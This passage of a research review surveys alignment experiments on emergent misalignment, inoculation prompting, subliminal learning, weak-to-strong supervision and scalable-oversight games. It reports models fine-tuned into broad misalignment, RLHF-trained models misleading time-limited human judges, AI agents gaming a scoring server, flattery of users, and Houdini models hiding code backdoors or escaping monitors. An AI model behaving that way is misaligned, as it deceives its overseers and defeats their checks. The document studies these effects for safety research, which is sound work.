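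Soligo, Turner and colleagues have argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment, and Turner's group had earlier suggested that it might be the more "stable" solution. Reinforcement learning experiments by Wang and colleagues support this view. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a numerical reward carries less information than a written example about the sort of character who would give such answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

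To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. Then they steered the model with each feature by artificially adding it to the model's activity or subtracting it. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. Adding any of them to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting any of them from the misaligned models improved their behaviour.

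The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The team proposes that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones because that makes the bad advice more probable, and these characters also give harmful answers on other subjects, such as robbing banks. Such a role, for example a "bad boy" persona, also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the misaligned reasoning models.

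The feature's activity also rose when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the behavioural test still gave 0%. Mild misalignment appeared when bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

The effect was also easy to reverse. Another 120 examples of secure code were enough to suppress the broad misalignment, and 120 correct health answers nearly did so. But after longer training, the model trained on correct health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training could therefore reduce the broad misalignment without equally reducing the habit of writing insecure code, even though the same examples had taught both.

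*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on four open-weight models, supports the persona account. Steering with a single feature could cause an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for texts that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

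### Is it really a persona?

Li and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly changes answers to questions that the original model already represented as similar to the training data. They doubt that a general evil persona is the right explanation.

To test this, they ran the original model on the training data and averaged its internal activity to get a center, then measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from it. After fine-tuning the model, they had GPT-5.4 score its answers to those prompts for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be less evil the further the prompt was from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning.

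The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any one answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which smooths out much of the variation. They also reported the correlation at the layer of each model where it was strongest, though it held across many layers.

They then changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. One original example pairs a question about whether a new exercise routine and supplements affect someone's eligibility to donate blood with false advice. In the new version, the same false advice appears inside a Python function. Across the models and datasets they tried, changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

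Format also affected how the model represented misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets end up with much the same misalignment direction, a pattern in the internal activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Li and colleagues compared such directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a Qwen model, the direction from bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 to the direction from unpopular tastes, but only 0.46 to the direction from the same medical advice written as code. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

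Removing a misalignment direction taken from a different model could increase misaligned answers. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil. Distance from the training data predicted the evil answers of the fine-tuned models (an average correlation of −0.75 over four models) but not those of the instructed ones (−0.08). They take this as evidence against the persona account. But the −0.08 is an average of very different results. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, the latter about the same as after fine-tuning.

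The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Steering shows that a persona feature can cause misbehaviour, but not that every dataset works through the same feature or that the feature is equally active on every question. Wang and colleagues themselves found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. A model seems to have several concepts of bad behaviour, and the content and format of the examples influence which of them training strengthens and on which questions.

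### Changing the lesson with one sentence

The educational control suggests that developers could change what a model learns by giving it a reason for the examples. Tan and colleagues turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. Before training, they add to each example an instruction that asks for the behaviour they don't want the model to pick up, then leave it out when they use the model.

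In the simplest experiment, the training examples were answers to school mathematics problems, all in Spanish and all in capital letters. A model normally learns both habits. But if each example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later tends to answer in English, in capitals. If the instruction is about capitals instead, the model answers in Spanish with normal lettering.

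Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of surprise. In next-token training, the push towards a word is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The capital letters are as unexpected as before, so the model still has to learn those.

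The separation isn't always complete. A small Qwen model trained with the Spanish instruction gave 35% of its answers in capitalised English under an ordinary prompt, and 75% when the prompt also asked it to be concise. The researchers don't explain why asking for concise answers matters so much.

The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code, to examples of cheating on tasks and to the unpopular tastes. In all three cases the models still learned the narrow habit but showed much less misalignment outside it. The instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour. One about subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one only about users often asking for code did not.

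An instruction also has to be one that the model connects with the behaviour, as an experiment with invented characters shows. Researchers first taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers, each with the instruction "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model hadn't learned to connect Alice with German, and the same second stage made it speak German as Bob too. In this case, knowing more helped the model to draw the intended lesson. An explanation couldn't have helped a CoinRun agent, because the agent had no concepts that an explanation could refer to.

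Inoculation doesn't remove what the model has learned. When Tan and colleagues gave models from the educational control the instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small fraction of the models' answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction. The educational reason apparently confined the broad lesson to certain contexts, so a test that didn't include one of those contexts would miss it.

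*Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a follow-up, found that its inoculation instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and found a better one, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". The method could do little about traits that no instruction could bring out. This limit matters for a system with concepts that people lack, since nobody could write an instruction that names such a concept.

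But a partial description may be enough. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code, and added a special string of characters to the requests for insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that was misaligned whenever the string appeared. Fine-tuning with an instruction that the assistant was evil only when the request contained "an unusual token" prevented most of this misalignment. The researchers knew what kind of trigger to describe, but the instruction didn't identify the exact string.

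### Owls in the numbers

Developers can add a reason to their examples only if they notice that the examples need one. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data in which people can't see it.

In the experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When Tan and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and about 30,000 examples, the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%.

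One proposed explanation is that a model's words are entangled, so that anything that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers, such as 087, slightly more likely. The teacher's preference for owls would then affect which numbers it produces, and a student that learned to reproduce those numbers would become more likely to say "owl". These links arise by accident in a particular model, so the effect should depend on the teacher and the student having the same base model.

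It isn't clear whether the student learns to love owls or just becomes more likely to say the word. When Tan and colleagues tried to block the effect with inoculation, an instruction to hate owls worked as well as one to love them, but an instruction to love birds didn't work at all. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that students of a wolf-loving teacher often named the wolverine, which suggests that pieces of words are involved. But students of a dragonfly-loving teacher often named bees, which are related to dragonflies only in meaning.

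Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The rank measures how much the addition can express. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training, it did so 1% of the time at rank 2, about 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model. The researchers didn't find it in Llama 3.1 at any rank they tried.

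The effect also depended on wording unrelated to animals. In one test, the researchers trained the Qwen model on the numbers with an instruction saying it was ChatGPT. When asked about animals under the same instruction, it named the wolf 97.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% when the instruction said it was Qwen. In other tests, where the instruction used Qwen's name throughout, most of the effect came from how the model processed that name.

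Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an artefact of the training method and an unreliable way to pass on traits. Their conclusion applies to the open-weight models they studied. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

This result is worrying for human feedback because a person who checked every list would have found only numbers. The model learned the trait through links between words and numbers that exist in the model but in no human's world model. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a signal that works through something the trainers lack. But the trait itself was familiar to people, and the researchers could detect it by asking the model about animals.

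### Lessons that nobody can name

In all these experiments, the researchers could name what the system might have learned, such as going right, speaking Spanish or liking owls. They needed to, because testing for it meant moving the coin or telling a grader what to look for. So the experiments are good evidence that feedback selects among concepts a model already has, and that context affects the selection. They can't show how often training selects a concept that nobody thought to test for.

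Wang and colleagues checked whether researchers could find such a concept without knowing in advance what the model would do. They ignored their test questions and looked only at which features became more active on the training data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. But to learn what a feature stood for, the team had to work out what the texts that activated it most had in common. If a feature stood for something outside human experience, people might see no pattern in those texts. Wang and colleagues also don't know how well they could have identified the features that caused misbehaviour without a test for it.

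Li and colleagues took eight questions and added one or a few random tokens to the end, which left the meaning unchanged for a human reader. A fine-tuned model's evil score for the same question, averaged over 30 answers, varied by about 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the model and on which tokens they had added. Distance from the training data didn't predict these changes, and in most cases neither did the misalignment direction. A direction fitted to the original model's activity on other prompts did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

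The original models therefore already distinguished between versions of a question that look equivalent to people, and fine-tuning made some of those distinctions affect behaviour. We can't tell from this whether these distinctions are concepts that people lack or just signs of brittleness in the models.

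## Experiments in which the overseer knows less than the learner

The researchers who moved the coin or collected the insecure code knew what the right behaviour was. An overseer who knows less than the learner is harder to study, because somebody has to know the right answers to tell whether training worked. Researchers therefore handicap the overseer, for example by using a small model or a person in a hurry, and keep the true answers for the final test.

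### A small model teaches a large one

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model as the overseer. They fine-tuned it on true answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on true answers to measure its performance with perfect teaching, which they call the strong ceiling. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

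The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 72%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0.

The labels fit the concept "the small model's answer" perfectly but the concept "the right answer" only approximately. PGR therefore roughly measures how far the student learned the second concept. Burns and colleagues' students did better than their supervisors in virtually every setting, by an amount that depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles,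 it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the two models were closer in size.

The method did worst on the third task, which was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. This task was the closest to actual feedback training, since a reward model makes the same prediction in RLHF. The PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even when the gap between the models was fairly small.

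With the same supervisor, larger students, which knew more, recovered a larger share of the gap on the language questions but a smaller share in chess. Even if the share stays constant, the student can fall further short of the ceiling. If the ceiling in the earlier example rose from 80% to 90% and the PGR stayed at 0.6, the student would improve from 72% to 78%, but it would be 12 points below the ceiling instead of 8.

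Burns and colleagues also found ways to improve the results. For the language questions, they changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Training in stages, with each model teaching a somewhat larger one, improved the chess results but did little for the language questions and nothing for preferences. For preferences, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the ratings. This raised the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4 when they also stopped the training at the best moment, which they could identify only by using the true answers.

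### Copying the teacher's mistakes

With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would give the same answers as its supervisor, and the PGR would be zero. Success therefore depends partly on the student not fitting the labels too closely. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes.

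However, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, the opposite of what would happen if more capable models were simply better mimics. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. This matters because the theorem on learnable mistakes implies that an overseer's errors mislead a system only if the system can predict them.

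Human errors may be easier for a language model to predict than a small model's errors, because pretraining consists largely of predicting text written by people. Results with small supervisors could then be too optimistic about human supervision. The bias could also go the other way, since human raters often disagree and some of their mistakes may follow no pattern that a model could learn. In initial experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. They suggest testing whether the results carry over to people by having third-grade schoolchildren supervise the strongest models.

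Another difference from the real case is that, for many of these tasks, the large model has probably read good answers to similar questions, whereas nobody will have written down what only a superhuman system knows. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet, so a model doesn't have to see a task's answers in pretraining to outdo its supervisor. But the image categories were ones people already use, so the experiment didn't test knowledge that people lack.

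Fine-tuning on the flawed labels also made the true answers easier to extract from the student's internal activity. The researchers trained simple probes on this activity for a subset of the language tasks, using the true answers. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original large model and 78% on the student, compared with 82% on a model fine-tuned directly on true answers. The probes on the student were also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so its internal activity contained correct information that its answers didn't reflect.

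Later theory explains part of this pattern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Its bounds indicate that the main limits are the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective. The practical advice is to use a weak teacher that is accurate and whose confidence matches how often it is right, and not to train the student on its labels for too long.

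### Nine agents search for a better method

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to human preferences between chat answers in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then had nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, look for better methods, and the agents reached 0.97 after five days.

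Several of the agents' methods used what the student had already learned to correct for the teacher's errors. One, with a PGR of 0.78, used the teacher's confidence and the student's predictions from before training to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong, then trained the student on the corrected labels. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that might separate true from false, without using any ground-truth labels. It gave little weight to examples where this pattern contradicted the teacher.

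According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47). The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. One of the agents' top methods produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model. The researchers suspect they asked the model for its opinions in too simple a way.

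So the poor result on preferences in 2023 wasn't a fixed limit, at least for small models. But the agents had help that a real overseer wouldn't have. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time a server returned a PGR computed from the true answers. No such score exists for questions that nobody can answer. The experiment is good evidence that a method can bring out nearly all of this student's ability with this teacher, but weaker evidence that anyone could recognise the right method without the answers.

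The agents also raised the score in ways the researchers hadn't intended. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests and read off the results. The researchers wanted methods for learning from a weak teacher, but the only feedback they gave was the PGR score. They were able to find and disqualify these tricks because they understood what the agents had done.

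### Judges with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with human overseers. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so the judges mainly lacked time rather than ability. Other people, working without a time limit, had established the right answers.

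The researchers trained the models on substitutes for these judges' verdicts. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to human ratings of similar answers and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

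After this training, judges approved of the answers more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. Judges also accepted many more wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
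| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Both models invented evidence for wrong answers, but judges found the trained model's evidence more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so judges had to rely more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. On one problem, the trained model's program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled judges far less often.

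Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this study but found serious problems in its code. During training, the program cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they couldn't check answers and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

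The critics reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

When the critics shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the model or the prompting as well as on the missing text.

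Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors would mislead people. The original study's first author told them that judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids. They also accept that rewarding human approval can teach a model to mislead.

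The figures in the table are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. They are more informative about an overseer who can't check the answers at all, such as a reward model without the passage. Training with that reward model made answers more persuasive but no more accurate. When the reward model could compare the answer with the passage, general human preferences were enough to improve accuracy considerably.

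### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly an overseer's judgement fails as the gap between overseer and learner widens. They used four games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. In Mafia, five villagers look for a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides of a question. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

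The researchers gave every model two Elo ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in that game. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, on which a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 1 time in 11.

They then related skill at each game to general ability g, for which they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. Their curve has three parts:

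E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

A model with general ability below g₁ can't really play. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂, more general ability doesn't improve its play, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses.

The slopes differed widely between games. In Mafia, Guards improved faster than Houdinis. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis hardly changed. In Backdoor Code, Guards started with an advantage but barely improved, while Houdinis improved steeply, mainly because the more capable ones were better at writing backdoors that worked. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable Houdinis were no more likely to get past the Guard.

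If the gap is too large for one Guard, people could proceed in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose both slopes are 1, and the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in game skill. A single stage succeeds 15% of the time. With two stages, each has a 43% chance, which gives 18% overall. With three, each has a 55% chance, but the overall chance drops to 16% because there is one more stage that can fail.

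Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines and the best number of stages to estimate the chance of success at a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate, and they were lower for larger gaps. The figure for Debate is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing at random.

These percentages are extrapolations, because the researchers tested only single stages and assumed that failures at different stages are independent. They also told the Houdinis to misbehave, which is different from testing a system that has its own reasons to. No one trained a Houdini on a Guard's verdicts, so the games measure the quality of the feedback but not what a learner would learn from it. A student might still do better than a poor overseer, as Burns and colleagues' students did, but it could learn very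 little from verdicts close to chance.

### Telling the model how good its overseer is

Developers who can't improve the overseer could still tell the system about the overseer's faults. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they use the trained model, they instead describe an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training. The idea is related to inoculation prompting, but here the model is supposed to learn how its behaviour should vary with the evaluator and extend that pattern to a better one.

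In their first experiment, the evaluators were four imaginary editors, one strong and one moderate on both the progressive and conservative sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers that argued an editor's own side well and the other side badly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these answers in three ways: with the correct description of the editor, with no description, and with descriptions assigned at random. They included the random descriptions to check whether any extra text would help. They then described the evaluator as unbiased and tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of requests for opposite sides of a political topic.

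The model with correct descriptions treated both sides equally well in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% for the model with no descriptions and 49.4% for the one with random descriptions. But the original Llama model, which had none of this training, scored 82.0%, though it also refused requests more often. Training on the biased examples alone therefore lowered the score by about 32 points, and adding correct descriptions recovered 15 of them. Harris and colleagues treat the figures as evidence only of the direction of the effect, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which graded the answers, is closely related to the model that wrote the training data.

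The second experiment was about flattery. A user offered an answer to a one-digit addition, such as 3 + 4, and the model had to say whether it was correct. The model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s for accepting one, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility and varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. The label gave s as a percentage of its maximum, from 33% to 100%, and the researchers set the label to 0% for the test.

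With correct labels, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with random ones. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels and 48.4% with random ones. These are averages over nine training runs. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, but in the other three it kept flattering the user, much as it had before training.

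The reward explains why the comparison came out so clearly. Averaged over all evaluators, s was 1, so a model without labels earned as much reward on average by accepting a wrong answer as by rejecting it. With correct labels, a model could learn that honesty earned more reward whenever the label was below 67%, as it was in half the training examples. The 0% label was new, but the model had already trained with many evaluators who rewarded honesty, so it only had to extrapolate. The researchers also chose which version of the model to keep by testing it with a strict label held out of training, which was possible because they knew the sums.

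Harris and colleagues argue that accurately describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving accurate feedback. This seems right for known faults such as political bias or a weakness for flattery. An overseer who knows less than the system will also have faults that she can't describe, because she doesn't know what she is missing. The researchers themselves note that a model might treat a description as a clue to who is really evaluating it, and ignore descriptions of evaluators who couldn't exist.

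Even a model that uses the description could interpret it in more than one way. Developers could train the system that guards the diamond with labels such as "the overseer watches one camera" and "the overseer watches five cameras", then ask it to answer for an overseer who sees everything. It might report the theft, or it might only simulate a more diligent observer. The training examples would fit both interpretations.

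## Measurements of what models represent as they grow

A system that simulates a well-informed observer can give the same answers as one that reports what it knows, so researchers also study the internal activity behind the answers. Their measurements bear on whether larger models have concepts more or less like ours. Human feedback needs less translation into the system's concepts if these become more like ours, but if they diverge, a goal is more likely to refer to something the system's world model no longer contains.

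### Comparing neighbours

A model represents each input as a long list of numbers. To compare two models, researchers look at which inputs each model gives similar lists. Comparing one model's lists with the other's entry by entry would be meaningless, because the lists can differ in length and the tenth number need not stand for the same thing in both.

Suppose one model sees photographs of seven things and another reads captions for them: a taxi, a bus, a lemon, an airport, a cat, a dog and a tiger. The image model's two nearest neighbours for the taxi are the bus and the lemon, perhaps because the taxi is yellow. The text model's are the bus and the airport. They share one neighbour out of two, so the taxi scores 0.5. If both models choose the dog and the tiger for the cat, the cat scores 1. In general, the score for item i is

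s(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of its k nearest neighbours in the two models. The average over all items measures how far the models agree. With n items, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this score to argue that AI models are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and text are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either will recover that world. Each additional task a model must perform rules out some ways of representing the world, and a larger model is more likely to find one that suits all its tasks. The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction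 hypothesis, but it concerns similarity between representations, not the two conditions that make a latent variable translatable.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with vision models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten.

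### Similar representations, different abilities

In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test within language, using three families of models trained on the same text. Pythia models are transformers, which can access every earlier token in a passage. Mamba and RWKV models compress the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. The researchers compared models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1,024 snippets of text.

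Agreement rose with size for all three pairs of families, with rank correlations of 0.57, 0.87 and 0.51. The scores reached more than 0.7, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. So larger models grouped the snippets more similarly, even though their designs were quite different.

Models with similar representations can still differ in ability. For example, two models can both represent a passage as being about Newton and apples when only one can recall which year it mentioned. In one test, Chen and colleagues planted 16 facts early in a passage of 1,900 tokens and asked about them at the end. Among models with nearly 3 billion parameters, Pythia answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, Mamba 5% and RWKV none. A larger rerun put Pythia 32 points ahead of Mamba. Across 74 pairs of models from different families, those with more similar representations even tended to differ more in this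 ability (a correlation of 0.48, or 0.30 after allowing for size).

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found a similar gap in 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters, tested on 800 reasoning problems. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities and is 1 for a perfect match. The models' representations matched more closely on problems that the models collectively failed (0.897) than on those they solved (0.830). The match also fell from 0.875 before the models committed to an answer to 0.274 afterwards. The paper proposes that on a hard problem a model spreads its attention thinly over the whole text, which makes its representation less distinct from other models'.

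These results suggest that large and small models are similar mostly in how they take in a request, and much less in how they work out what to do. So when a large model and a small, well-understood one have similar representations of a request, there is less reason to hope that they will do similar things with it.

### What the scores exaggerate

Chen and colleagues, like Huh and colleagues, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this favours large models. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, whereas two 48-layer models have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. Width also affects measures such as CKA, because two unrelated models appear more similar when their lists of numbers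 are longer relative to the number of items.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the items in one model, so that its taxi lines up with the other model's lemon, and then recomputing the best score. Repeating this many times shows how high a score chance alone can produce for models of that size. After the correction, the apparent growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Image and text models still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge only on which things are near which.

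*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports much the same pattern for 204 pairs of models. Larger vision models showed more agreement when the researchers required only a loose match between two models' similarities. As the researchers required a closer match, agreement fell and the advantage of size faded.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images there are many cars, and the nearest might be one in the same pose for an image model but one of the same make for a text model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. The agreement score between one image model and one text model, based on 10 nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs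 of image models and pairs of text models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

The measure gets stricter as the collection grows, because 10 neighbours are a far smaller share of 15 million items than of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items, the image and text models agreed about as well in large collections as in small ones. The models share broad categories such as "car", but each orders the members of a category differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap.

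The effect of model strength likewise depended on how many nearest items were compared. On a million items, stronger language models still agreed more with the vision model about the nearest 1%, but this trend vanished for the nearest 10 items. Koepke and colleagues also reran the original test with 55 language models. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models fell below the trend that older ones had suggested. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to text prediction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reviews four such studies and notes that they use different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models.

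Image and text models stop agreeing at the level of fine distinctions, and these distinctions matter for feedback. Nearly everyone would group a stabbing with a beating under "harm", and a model could probably do so too. It is harder to judge cases within or at the edge of a category, such as whether a painful truth harms the person who hears it.

### Agreement with people

Two models can agree perfectly with each other while disagreeing with people. If both have learned to rely on snow in the background, like the classifier that labeled snowy scenes "wolf", each will place a husky in the snow next to a wolf in the snow, and their agreement score will be 1. A person might place the husky next to a poodle. Models that learned from the same web pages, with similar designs and objectives, can easily share a mistake or a shortcut.

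Representations may also agree for reasons unrelated to learning. Chen and colleagues built small hybrid models with an attention part and a recurrent part. The two parts were most alike before any training, with a neighbour score of 0.576, compared with 0.284 in models that had learned the task. The researchers had expected the parts to become more alike as the models learned. Two random networks that read the same tokens both preserve some of the similarities between the tokens. A high score should therefore be compared with the score of an untrained model, but few reports of convergence include this comparison.

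Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what the shared part consists of. For each of 162 vision models, they broke the pattern of similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects into 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for animals, another for food and another for anything red. They then calculated how consistently each dimension appeared in the other models.

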